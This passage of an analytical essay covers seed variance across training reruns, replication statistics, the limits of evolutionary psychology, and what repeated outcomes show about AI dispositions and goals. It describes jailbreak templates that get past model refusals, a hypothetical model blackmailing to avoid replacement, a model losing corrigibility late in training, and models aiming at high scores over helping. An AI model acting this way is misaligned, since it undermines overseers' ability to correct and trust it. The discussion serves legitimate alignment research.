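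A plot can also mislead, since small samples from a single broad distribution often have gaps. To check, a researcher can fit the scores with one distribution and then with a mixture of two, and measure the improvement in fit. The mixture nearly always fits better because it has more parameters. The researcher therefore simulates many data sets of the same size from the single distribution, fits both models to each, and counts how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data. The single distribution should allow for scores that pile up at 0 or 1, as rates often do, or the researcher may mistake the pile for a cluster.

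New runs provide a simpler test. Suppose the first 20 runs leave a gap between 0.3 and 0.7, where the best-fitting single distribution would put 30 per cent of runs. Under that distribution, the probability that ten new runs would all fall outside the gap is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. The researcher has to fix the boundaries of the gap before seeing the new runs.

The three Greek-reasoning runs, with accuracies of 76.2, 76.4 and 68.7 per cent, may show clustering. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that this looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. Three draws from one bell-shaped distribution would include two scores this close together, relative to the full range, about 4 per cent of the time. But nobody had predicted the pattern, and other patterns would have looked equally striking. Even if the low run belongs to a separate group, one case in three gives a 95 per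 cent interval of 1 to 91 per cent for the frequency of such runs.

Other measurements can make a cluster more believable. On the logic questions, changing the seed reduced one model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent, while its accuracy on false and undecidable statements stayed about the same. With the new seed, it apparently answered "unknown" where it had answered "true" before. If several low-scoring runs shared a change like this, they would be much more likely to form a real group.

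### How many seeds a comparison needs

For two independent groups, the usual estimate of the runs needed in each group is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² ÷ δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, z₂ is 0.84, which makes n about 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ². Halving the difference to detect quadruples the number of runs.

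*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives estimates that match this formula. The table lists them with two others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detection, and Reveron-Fonseca's figures are for pairs of runs with the same seed.

| Estimate | Standard deviation between seeds | Difference to detect | Runs per group |
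|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | 5 points | 5 points | 16 |
| Verma | 5 points | 3 points | 44 |
| Verma | 5 points | 2 points | about 99 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | about 11 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 4.4 points | 3.2 points | about 40 |
| Reveron-Fonseca, success rate | estimated from 30 pairs | 10 points | about 10 |
| Reveron-Fonseca, yes-or-no verdict | estimated from 30 pairs | 10 points | about 100 |

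Failure disclosure varies much more than most test scores. With its standard deviation of 0.185, the formula requires 14 runs per group to detect a difference of 0.20, and 54 to detect a difference of 0.10.

All these numbers depend on a good estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had only three runs, so their 95 per cent interval for σ was 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the lower value, three runs per group would be enough to detect their largest effect, but at the higher value they would need about 400. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds. Even then, the true standard deviation could be 1.8 times the estimate, which would more than triple the number of runs needed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that these calculations can give the wrong error rates when scores don't meet the assumptions of the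 test, for example when they fall into two clusters.

To test whether a change makes training more consistent, researchers have to compare spreads instead of averages. With 20 runs per group and bell-shaped scores, one standard deviation must be about 1.6 times the other before the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level.

### The cost of full reruns

Pretraining each of Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-weight models took about 15,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, according to Chang and colleagues. Twenty such runs would take 300,000 chip-hours, and the 29 needed to find an outcome that occurs in one run in ten would take 435,000. Most researchers therefore have to use substitutes that need less computing.

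| Substitute | Saving | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | A 1-billion-weight run on 100 billion tokens needs about a fifteenth of the compute of one of the 7-billion-weight runs | Whether the result holds at full size |
| Late forks | Only the end of training is repeated | Chance events before the fork |
| Rerunning only post-training | Pretraining is done once | Differences between pretraining runs |

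Reruns that fork late in training tend to understate the spread, as they usually did in the failure-disclosure study. Even that study's complete reruns of reinforcement learning began from the same pretrained model, so they left out any variation that rerunning pretraining would have added.

That missing variation can be large. Chang and colleagues tested their models with 91 templates, which are standard texts wrapped around a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67 per cent of model pairs when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27 per cent when the pretraining seed changed. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, a new post-training seed reversed their order 2.2 per cent of the time, while a new pretraining seed reversed it 25.3 per cent of the time. A researcher who repeated only the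 post-training would have thought the ranking much more stable than it was.

This doesn't hold for every behaviour. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT models in which changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed. A small experiment that varies both stages can show which one should get most of the budget. Using three pretrained models with one post-training seed each reduced the standard error of the average failure-to-refuse rate from 3.44 points to 1.99.

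### From small models to large ones

Evidence on whether small models are good substitutes is mixed. The pretraining run influences refusal over a modest range of sizes. Chang and colleagues found that two models' refusal profiles correlated more closely when the models shared a pretraining run than when they shared only the data, by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Failure disclosure also varied widely in Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

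A single change in training can have one effect that carries over to a larger model and another that doesn't. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied models that fill in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. They trained the models to give low probability to wrong tokens, so that the models could find and replace their own errors. This worked better than standard fine-tuning at both 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights. The training also raised scores above the original model's on one test of writing programs from scratch, but only at the smaller size.

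The form of the test matters too. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight models still scored at chance on the standard form of MMLU, but above chance on the form with written-out answers. Among 70 fully trained models, scores on the two forms correlated at 0.92. A well-chosen test can therefore make small models more informative, provided someone has compared the two forms in larger models.

Researchers can use many small runs to estimate the spread and a few large ones to check whether the main result holds at the larger size. If every small run shows a disposition, one large run without it is enough to show that it doesn't always appear there. Three large runs that all show it are weaker evidence that it always appears, since a disposition with a 0.5 probability of appearing in each run would appear in all three one time in eight.

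## What evolutionary psychology can infer without a rerun

Evolutionary psychologists claim that many human motives and mental capacities are adaptations, which exist because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Their proposals include a mechanism for detecting people who cheat in an exchange, a fear of snakes, and men's preference for women with a waist about 0.7 times as wide as the hips, which Devendra Singh interpreted as a way of choosing fertile mates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's definition, which makes this historical claim explicit: a trait is an adaptation for a task only if members of a population have it now because selection favoured it in their ancestors for performing that task.

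Whether selection produced a motive is a different question from whether the motive would evolve again. Citrate use in the LTEE spread because it helped the bacteria that had it, so it is an adaptation, but it has appeared in only one of twelve populations. A motive could likewise be an adaptation and still be contingent.

### One run and no saved states

Human evolution has happened only once, and nobody can revive a population from a million years ago or start twelve copies of it. Fossils preserve the shapes of skulls and thigh bones but not motives.

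If a researcher named a trait in advance and a single run then produced it, the lower 95 per cent confidence limit on the trait's probability would be only 5 per cent. The human case provides even less information, because people ask why a motive evolved after finding that humans have it. They would find the same motive in themselves whether it arose in one replay out of a thousand or in every replay.

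### Why a universal motive could still be an accident

Evolutionary psychologists often test their hypotheses with surveys in many countries, because they expect the whole species to share complex adaptations. These surveys can show that a preference isn't a local custom. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a preference can be widespread without being an adaptation, so the surveys don't test the evolutionary part of the hypothesis.

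Comparing human societies is no better as a test of convergence. All living humans share ancestors, and a motive that was already universal among those ancestors could have reached every society by inheritance, whether it first became universal by accident or because selection would produce it every time. Similarly, six of the LTEE populations started out unable to use arabinose because they descend from the same strain, so the trait they share has a single origin.

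People everywhere may also develop the same trait because they grow up in similar conditions. If every child went to school, reading would look like a universal human capacity, although it was invented far too recently to be an adaptation.

A comparison with language models, which is not from the evolutionary psychology literature, may make the problem clearer. Suppose that a thousand companies fine-tune the same pretrained model for different purposes, and all the resulting assistants have the same odd habit. The habit is evidently robust to later training. But it may have come from the seed of the one pretraining run they share, in which case a new pretraining run might produce a thousand assistants without it. The refusal profiles that Chang and colleagues compared depended on the pretraining run in much this way. Human societies are like the fine-tuned assistants, but even less independent,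 because they also copy one another.

Some invented numbers show how little a survey of societies can add. Suppose that a convergent motive evolves in 80 per cent of the lineages that face a certain problem, and a contingent one in 10 per cent. Once either kind is universal in an ancestral population, its descendants inherit it, so finding it in a thousand societies favours neither explanation. Now suppose that a researcher chooses four other lineages that faced the problem, without knowing how they turned out, and finds that three of them evolved the motive independently. That result is

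(0.8³ × 0.2) ÷ (0.1³ × 0.9) ≈ 114

times as probable if the motive is convergent. Four suitable lineages therefore provide far more evidence than a thousand societies.

### Natural replays in other species

The anole lizards of the Caribbean come close to a set of such lineages, as the evolutionary biologist Jonathan Losos describes in the interview *Does Evolution Repeat Itself?* (Mirsky 2017). On each of the four largest islands (Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico), one or a few ancestral species gave rise to a set of specialists. One kind lives low on tree trunks and has long legs for running and jumping. Another creeps along twigs on very short legs, and a third lives high in the trees and has large toe pads. The twig species on Jamaica looks much like the one on Puerto Rico but evolved separately. When a whole set of species evolves repeatedly, coincidence is a much less likely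 explanation than when a single species does.

All anoles started with similar genes and bodies, however, which probably made similar outcomes more likely. Blount and colleagues found that closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do, though there are exceptions. The anoles therefore show what tends to evolve from an anole starting point, much as late forks of a training run show what tends to happen after a certain checkpoint. If several primates had independently evolved the same motive, that would be evidence that it tends to evolve in primates, but weaker evidence that it would evolve in any social animal.

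Crows and apes offer a more distant comparison, this time of behaviour. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and use tools to get insect larvae out of dead wood, while chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and most of its living descendants don't make tools, so crows and apes very probably acquired the ability separately. Toolmaking evidently doesn't require hands or a primate's brain. But two cases aren't enough to estimate how often toolmaking would evolve, and they provide no evidence about more specific motives, such as jealousy.

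Other animals get larvae out of wood without tools. Woodpeckers hammer with their beaks and pull out the larvae with long, bristly tongues. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, gnaws through the wood with chisel-like teeth and reaches in with a long, flexible finger. Blount and colleagues explain the difference by the animals' ancestry, since birds have no teeth or hands and primates have no beaks. Someone who knew only that an animal had to extract larvae from wood could not have predicted which of these solutions it would evolve.

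Contingency is a serious problem for any argument that starts from a task our ancestors faced and infers the mental mechanism that must have evolved to deal with it. Our ancestors had to choose mates and keep allies, but there may have been several ways to do so, requiring different motives. A lineage may also get stuck with one solution because it can't easily reach a better one.

### Evolving behaviour on purpose

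Biologists can run real replays with animals that breed quickly. In one field experiment that Losos described to Mirsky, researchers took lizards from an island with large trees and released them on tiny Bahamian islands with thin, scrubby vegetation. Fifteen years later the lizards there had shorter legs, as the researchers had predicted. Some of the change could have come from growing up on narrow perches, since young lizards raised on broad surfaces grow longer legs, but most of it was genetic. Researchers would also need to check whether a change in behaviour was genetic, because animals in similar environments may learn the same things.

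In another experiment, John Endler moved guppies from a pool with predatory fish to one without them, and the guppies became much more colourful within two years. Female guppies prefer colourful males, so this behavioural preference helped cause the change rather than resulting from it.

The outcome of a rerun can also be a behaviour. Theodore Garland's laboratory has bred four separate lines of house mice for running on wheels, and another four without regard to running. All four selected lines came to run much farther than the others, but an unusual trait that roughly halves the muscle in the hind legs persisted in only two of them. This mix of repeated and unrepeated changes is similar to the pattern in bacteria.

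Experiments like these can test general ideas, such as whether selection on a behaviour changes it reliably, but they are much less informative about a particular human motive. The breeder chooses the behaviour and rewards it directly, as a grader does in reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how often the behaviour would arise under natural conditions. Mice are also very different from the ancestors of humans, so selection starts with different traits.

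### Counting origins and failures

Comparisons between species are easy to overcount. There are many species of chameleon, but they inherited their characteristic features from a single ancestor, so they represent one origin. The same mistake would have a large effect on the invented example. If the three successful lineages had all inherited the motive from one ancestor, they would count as a single success, and the ratio would fall from 114 to

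(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 1.8.

Successes are also easier to notice than failures, which was the weakness of Conway Morris's list. Suppose a book on convergent evolution describes three independent origins of a motive but leaves out 27 lineages that faced the same problem and never evolved it. The true rate is 3 in 30, the same rate the example assumed for a contingent motive. A complete count is difficult because researchers have to decide which lineages faced the same problem, and species in similar surroundings don't always take up the same way of life. Losos said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Replaying the tape of life* that it is "not useful just to keep adding to the two lists" of convergences and failures, and that the question now is why convergence happens in some cases and not others.

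Starting with a place instead of a trait can reduce the bias. Blount and colleagues suggest New Zealand, which had no native land mammals apart from bats. If evolution always filled the same roles with the same sorts of animal, the islands should have produced close equivalents of the mammals found elsewhere. Instead they had kiwis, moas, flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground. This is only one place, but it includes cases where evolution did not converge.

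Human traits are especially hard to compare in this way because hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, evolved only once. Kaplan (2002) adds in *Historical Evidence and Human Adaptations* that for many traits that interest evolutionary psychologists, our closest living relatives are too different from us to provide meaningful data. The method works better for traits that vary among humans or that humans share with many other apes, though the shared traits are probably simpler than the ones evolutionary psychologists have mostly studied.

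### Lewontin's demand for evidence

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin thought these obstacles were probably permanent. Downes's *Evolution of Mind(s)* summarises Lewontin's 1998 chapter on the evolution of cognition. Lewontin argued that showing that selection produced language requires evidence that linguistic ability varied among our remote ancestors, that the variation was heritable, and that those with more of the ability left more offspring because of it. Nobody can carry out breeding experiments on humans, about 7 million years separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, and fossils preserve little evidence of cognition.

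Even if language was a by-product of a larger brain, a theorist would still have to show that the larger brain was an advantage. *Can we know the evolution of human cognition?* (2012) quotes Lewontin's verdict on how cognition arose and changed: "we cannot know. Tough luck." In an earlier passage from 1990, which Browne quotes in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, Lewontin allowed that some of the existing stories might be true, but objected that nobody knew how to find out which.

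A replay could supply the observations Lewontin wanted, as competitions with revived ancestors do in the LTEE. But LTEE researchers have also learned a good deal about adaptation without replays, by sequencing the bacteria and working out what the mutations do. Lewontin's demand for direct evidence from the remote past seems too strict if other evidence can make one explanation much more probable than its rivals.

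### Smith's matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith argues in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) that evolutionary psychology as currently practised is impossible because of what she calls the matching problem. A researcher has to show that a mechanism in modern minds does the same job as one in ancestral minds, and that it does so because it descends from the ancestral one. Resemblance isn't enough, because similar experiences could produce similar mechanisms in each generation without anyone inheriting a specialised one.

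In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), a summary for the website ProSocial World, Smith adds that even the boundaries of a mechanism are uncertain. "Avoiding predators" could be one problem with one solution, or several narrower problems, each with its own solution. The choice between one and several also affects any count of convergences, as it did in the dispute over citrate use.

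A reply on the same website, *Is evolutionary psychology impossible*, uses one of Smith's own examples to give a good answer to the claim that the whole field is impossible. Smith accepts that the eye-blink reflex is an adaptation our ancestors had, partly because it occurs in all groups of mammals and also in birds. If comparison with other species can solve the matching problem for blinking, it can in principle solve it for psychological traits that humans share with other animals. The reply suggests mother-infant attachment, disease avoidance and emotional expression as candidates.

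But the comparison works here because the species inherited the trait from a common ancestor, so it is poor evidence of convergence. A reflex that mammals and birds share by descent evolved once. Its survival in so many lineages suggests that selection preserves it, just as a bacterial population usually keeps a useful trait it already has. That survival doesn't show how often the reflex would evolve in animals that lacked it.

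The reply concedes that traits found only in humans are harder, with language as its main example. Genetic evidence may help. Rare mutations in the gene *FOXP2* seem to disrupt language development, and DNA that helps control the gene changed unusually fast in the human lineage. The reply calls this evidence "suggestive at best", because selection may have favoured the gene's other effects. Even a perfect genetic record would show only what selection did in our own lineage, not whether it would do the same in another.

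### What a successful prediction can confirm

Without a replay or related species that offer a useful comparison, evolutionary psychologists rely mainly on arguments from good design. If a mechanism has many parts that fit together to perform a task, develops reliably in nearly everyone and would have helped our ancestors, natural selection plausibly explains it. The great advantage of this argument is that it can work for a trait that evolved only once. But good design doesn't imply convergence. For example, an elephant's trunk is well suited to grasping things, even though elephants evolved only once.

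Inferring a purpose from a design can also go wrong. The foot of the early bird *Archaeopteryx* looks suited to grasping, but it could have been for grasping branches or prey. Matsumoto (2021), in *Making Sense of the Relationship Between Adaptive Thinking and Heuristics*, uses this example in discussing the "bootstrap strategy", a method defended by the philosopher Edouard Machery. Researchers start with a known psychological trait and infer what selection might have favoured in the past. From this, they predict something new about the trait, or a trait nobody has described, and test the prediction on living people.

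The anthropologist Edward Hagen, who endorses the strategy, gives the example that the preferences women everywhere have in partners today suggest what ancestral women preferred. Those ancestral preferences would have affected which mating strategies succeeded for men. Matsumoto objects that each step is uncertain, so combining them may only build "a house of cards". The reasoning avoids circularity only if the final test doesn't depend on the observations that suggested the hypothesis. If researchers start from the fact that many men seek status and end by confirming it, their reasoning about the past has added nothing. Confirming a prediction that nobody would otherwise have made is much better evidence.

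Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a Non-evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, call the lack of comparative evidence a "red herring". In their view, evolutionary psychologists are mainly trying to find out how minds work now, and use evolutionary theory as a source of ideas. That is a reasonable defence of the field as a way of discovering mechanisms. But on this defence, the field can't claim to know whether those mechanisms had to evolve, since an idea about how jealousy works can be correct whatever jealousy's evolutionary history.

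Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, describe three hypotheses from the field that researchers have tested and refuted, including the proposal that women's preferences in partners shift around ovulation. They recommend asking of any prediction whether the hypothesis could still be true if the prediction failed. If it could, the failure wouldn't refute the hypothesis.

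The claim that a human motive is convergent is hard to test with evidence from living people alone. Suppose researchers predict that a certain kind of jealousy exists in every society. If they find several societies without it, it might still evolve in most replays and have been suppressed by local customs in those societies. If they find it everywhere, it might still be an accident that all humans inherited. A study of distantly related species that faced similar problems could provide evidence against the claim, provided the researchers chose the species before knowing which of them were jealous.

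## What repeated outcomes show about a model's dispositions and goals

Researchers who rerun a model's training can count how often a tendency reappears, which evolutionary psychologists can't do for a human motive. But the count describes the training process, and inferring a model's goals from it takes several more steps.

Models' choices of "random" numbers are a good example, because they show a clear pattern and nobody suspects a goal behind it. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, on 15 tasks such as choosing a random digit. They worded each task in 100 ways and collected 2,000 answers per wording. A pretrained model's most common answer depended on the wording. For example, it was 7 for one version of the digit task and 1 for another. After supervised fine-tuning, all the wordings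 of a task produced nearly the same distribution of answers, which closely matched the pretrained model's distribution for one of the wordings. Later training mostly made the most common answers even more common.

A model that favours 7 however people ask has a disposition, but presumably no goal of filling the world with sevens. To get from a repeated behaviour to a goal, a researcher has to establish four things:

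1. The behaviour returns in most reruns.
2. Something the reruns have in common causes it.
3. It comes from a disposition that also appears outside the original test.
4. The disposition exists because the model pursues a goal.

Rerunning training tests only whether a behaviour returns. To find out why it returns, researchers have to change the things the runs share, one at a time, as in a data ablation. The cause may even be the test itself, as it was when all ten of Madaan and colleagues' models scored near chance on the standard form of MMLU.

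To show that models have a disposition, researchers need to test the finished models in varied ways. In Liu and colleagues' survey experiment, an apparent political leaning seems to have been partly a preference for high or low option numbers.

Attributing a goal to a model requires even more evidence. A model that pursues a result should look for another method when its usual one stops working, and should stop using a method that no longer affects the result. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in a test where blackmail could prevent its replacement. If it still does so when blackmail can't affect the decision, it may be acting out a familiar story instead of trying to survive. Running such tests on the model from each rerun could show whether a goal is convergent, which counting acts of blackmail could not.

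The connection between a model's written reasoning and its actions can also vary between training runs, so reading the reasoning does not remove the need for repeated runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds for each. It reports how far the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning. With the accuracy reward, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so its direction changed with the seed, although the result of each run was statistically significant on its own. With the faithfulness reward, the effect was more consistent, at +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063, but three runs are too few to show that the reward made the difference.

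### High and low path dependence

How much researchers can learn about one training run from another depends on how easily small events divert training. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) describes two extremes of path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger use the term more broadly than Desjardins, for any sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. An inductive bias is anything that inclines a training process towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hebbar and Hubinger remained mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth.

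Under high path dependence, what a model learns early survives and shapes what it learns later. A feature that does a job well enough leaves little gradient for building a better one, so whichever feature forms first can become permanent. The results of a check halfway through training would then usually hold for the final model, which would be useful because a half-trained model is probably simpler and easier to examine. A small early intervention could also have a lasting effect. But two laboratories using similar training methods could get models with different goals, so one laboratory's safety tests would provide little evidence about the other's model.

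There is good evidence that early training can have lasting effects. A commenter on the post cited *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), which found that pretraining can "ossify" a model's weights, so that they adapt less well to new data. Chang and colleagues later found that the pretraining run strongly influenced models' refusal profiles.

Under low path dependence, training reaches much the same result whatever the order of events. Late in training, a more efficient mechanism may replace several others, along with any differences between them. Something like this happens in grokking, where a network first memorises its examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. One laboratory's results would then be informative about another's, but checks made early in training could be misleading. In one of Hebbar and Hubinger's examples, a model seems corrigible, meaning willing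 to accept correction, until a new mechanism that forms near the end of training destroys the part responsible for this.

There is also evidence for this picture. In the comments, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed to induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They form suddenly, at around the same point in training, in models of many sizes and designs, although Nanda added that the timing seemed sensitive to how a model represents the positions of words. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a clearer case of convergence in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers paired images of the same digit and measured the share of pairs that met a certain geometric condition. Among untrained networks of the simpler of two designs, the share ranged from 13 to 99.96 per cent. After training with five different seeds,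 it ranged only from 88.82 to 89.02 per cent. On this measure, the trained networks kept almost no trace of where they started, like Beatty's marble.

Both extremes may therefore be partly right. Robert Kirk replied to the post that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others not. Hubinger agreed, adding that developers could try to influence how path-dependent training is. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) supports this, finding that a network's sensitivity to its seed depended heavily on hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. Another commenter suggested that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular behaviours, and most of the replays since then fit that description.

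Another commenter expected the most important path dependence to arise where a model's behaviour affects its own training data, as in reinforcement learning. The failure-disclosure study fits this expectation, but the phrase tied to a marker in the prompt was stable, which shows that the training method isn't the only factor.

That study also bears on whether path dependence is a single scale, a question Hebbar and Hubinger left open. If it is, then the better the middle of a run predicts its end, the worse one run should predict another. But neither the halfway point of a run nor another run predicted the final disclosure rate well, and the rule about the marker was stable both within and across runs. Path dependence therefore seems to be more than one property, and a laboratory can't infer from wide variation between runs that its early checks will be reliable.

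### Small accidents and deliberate nudges

Even when every rerun has the same outcome, that outcome may be easy to change on purpose. New seeds produce small, random changes, and a commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued that a deliberate change can produce outcomes that random ones almost never would.

The commenter's example was a small network, 500 units wide, that learned a boundary between classes in toy data. Ordinary training gave one boundary. The commenter then added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, removed it after about 100 steps, and continued training as normal. The network settled on a different boundary and kept it for at least 5,000 steps.

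Suppose ordinary training reaches some outcome from only one in 10¹⁵ random starting points. A million reruns with new seeds would have about one chance in a billion of finding it. But reaching it on purpose takes only about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and one commenter thought a simple nudge could easily supply that much. Another participant accepted the point but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference for the starting points that training normally uses.

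The objection is correct, and the disagreement is about wording. Even if a disposition returns in 20 runs out of 20, that is no evidence of how hard it would be to remove or replace. Training Lu and colleagues' model on safety text for a short period at the end was enough to change how much of its refusal behavior it later lost.

Researchers can test whether outcomes fall into a few stable clusters by applying the same nudge for different lengths of time and then returning to ordinary training. Hebbar and Hubinger reasoned that if such clusters exist, a weak nudge should fade almost completely and a strong enough one should stick. If the final outcome changes gradually with the length of the nudge, the clusters are less likely to exist.

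### What all the reruns share

Reruns with new seeds keep the same text, architecture and reward, and usually the same developers, so comparing them can't show what would happen if any of these changed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers who compare seeds implicitly treat the differences between them as noise.

The digit networks show how much the choices held fixed between reruns can matter. The simpler networks' scores differed by only 0.2 points across five seeds, but ranged from 89.04 to 93.03 per cent across three optimizers. *Neural Expansion* reasonably calls this difference of about 4 points mild, but it is 20 times the range between seeds. A researcher who had changed only the seed would have greatly overestimated how precisely other training recipes would reproduce the result.

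If a claim is about recipes in general, the unit of analysis is the recipe, so 20 successes with one recipe count as one success. One run with each of 20 different recipes would be much better evidence, provided the recipes really were different.

Training processes that are described as independent may still share influences. Samanta and colleagues found that a spread of random answers from one family's pretrained model could predict what the other family's model would settle on after fine-tuning. They describe the two post-training processes as independent, but the Allen Institute for AI developed both and based OLMo 2's post-training on its recipe for Tulu 3. The shared recipe could explain some of the agreement, and so could common habits in the human text that both base models learned from.

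Despite this objection, agreement between reruns is useful to a developer who plans to use the same recipe again, because it shows what the recipe usually produces. But a disposition that one company's models always have isn't necessarily a natural result of training language models.

### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Rerunning training may produce two models that behave alike for different reasons. One might refuse a request based on an internal representation of the likely harm, and the other because the request contains a suspicious word. Both would give the same results on ordinary tests, but only the second would refuse to help with a chemistry lesson because it mentions explosives.

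Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that, near the point where an ability first appears, different seeds can produce separate clusters of behaviour on new examples. Other work has linked such clusters to different internal mechanisms. But Biderman and colleagues also cite a study in which the high-level mechanisms stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, even though the particular neurons did not. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) reports that, on three simple tasks, networks learned the same features whether they learned steadily or by grokking, but encoded them differently. Whether two models share a mechanism therefore depends on the level of description, as does whether they reached the same outcome.

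For a claim about dispositions, a difference in mechanism matters if it would lead to different behaviour in some situation people care about. Such a difference may stay hidden until researchers give the models an unusual kind of test, as with McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, or train them further, as with Lu and colleagues' branches. Researchers can look for it by giving all the reruns unfamiliar tasks and the same additional training. If the models still agree, a hidden difference is less worrying, though no set of tests can cover every situation that will arise after deployment.

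Repeated outcomes are weaker evidence about a model's goals than about its dispositions. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to score highly may behave identically as long as helping earns high scores. If twenty training reruns all produce models that behave helpfully under those conditions, any number of them could have either goal. To tell the goals apart, a researcher has to create situations where helping and scoring well require different actions and that the models don't recognise as tests.

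### Evolution as a guide to AI goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that AI systems will end up with goals their developers didn't intend. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), bears most directly on replays. They argue that friendship derives distantly from our ancestors' need for allies, and romantic love from their mating patterns, and that even curiosity could have taken a different form. The details of each trait depended on how sophisticated our ancestors' brains were when they needed it, because evolution followed whatever shortcut was available. A replay could therefore produce intelligent creatures with quite different values.

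This is plausible, but a single history can't show how often human values would return. Yudkowsky and Soares also combine contingency with unpredictability. In a passage quoted in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, they call the link between an AI's training and its eventual concerns "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance". But an outcome can be unpredictable and still occur in every run. OpenAI did not foresee ChatGPT's goblins, but its reward favoured them so consistently that another run might well have produced them too. An unwanted goal that returned in every rerun would support their pessimism at least as well as one that varied.

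*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* argues that a small difference in goals could last. It notes that people use their current preferences to decide what kind of people to become. An AI that could revise its own preferences would also start from the ones training had given it, so two reruns with slightly different goals might each preserve their own. High path dependence would then continue after training. Rerunning ordinary training can measure the initial differences, but not whether such an AI would later preserve them.

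Quintin Pope answered an earlier version of the argument from evolution in 2023, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution did not make humans value inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. According to a summary of the piece, Pope's explanation is that ancestral humans had no concept of it, so evolution had nothing to attach a reward to. If that is right, the same failure would occur in every replay whose creatures lacked the concept, but it would be a poor guide to language models, which learn human concepts from text before anyone trains them to be helpful.

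Pope's reply weakens the analogy but doesn't show that AI goals would be repeatable. A model can have a concept of honesty and still learn to value something else. In a 2022 survey of research on inductive biases, Pope concluded that humans and AI systems probably share some of these biases, such as those that come from learning in noisy, imperfect steps. Shared biases would make similar results more likely. But the biases in the survey concern mathematical properties such as smoothness, and Pope acknowledged that they are hard to connect to values or deception.

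Zack M. Davis's fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) identifies a more useful point of disagreement. Its optimist, Simplicia, argues that natural selection gave our ancestors very sparse feedback. It favoured some genes over others but did not specify which motives should produce the favoured behaviour, so those motives depended on many accidents of the ancestral environment. She adds that developers can supply as much feedback as they like, and that billions of examples constrain a model far more tightly. The pessimist, Doomimir, replies that ancestral humans would also have looked well adapted to their task, and that human motives stopped serving that task only in the modern world.

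The replays support part of each position. Simplicia is right that closer constraints make outcomes more repeatable, as the comparison of phrases with and without a marker shows. But dense feedback constrains a model only on the examples it covers. The copies of BERT gave different answers on a kind of sentence that their training examples had left open. Reinforcement learning for long tasks often gives a single score for thousands of words, which is much closer to evolution's sparse feedback. If goals form mainly at that stage, they could vary between reruns even when pretraining is highly repeatable. Nobody has yet shown that they do, because the published replays mostly measure behaviour.

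### Contingent but strong

A disposition that would seldom reappear if training were rerun can still strongly affect the behaviour of a model that has it. Similarly, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, human friendship is an accident of primate history, yet people risk their lives for their friends.

If a harmful disposition appears in one training run out of 20, a developer who trains and deploys one model has a 5 per cent chance of giving every user a model with that disposition. The developer could reduce this risk by training several models, testing them and deploying a better one, provided the tests can detect the problem. If the disposition appears in all 20 runs, choosing another seed won't help much, and the developer would have to change the data, the reward or some other part of the training process.

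### Reading the patterns

The conclusions in the table assume enough runs, and tests reliable enough to rule out measurement noise.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with nearly every new seed | The disposition is convergent under this recipe | Which shared factor causes it; whether other recipes or a deliberate nudge would change it |
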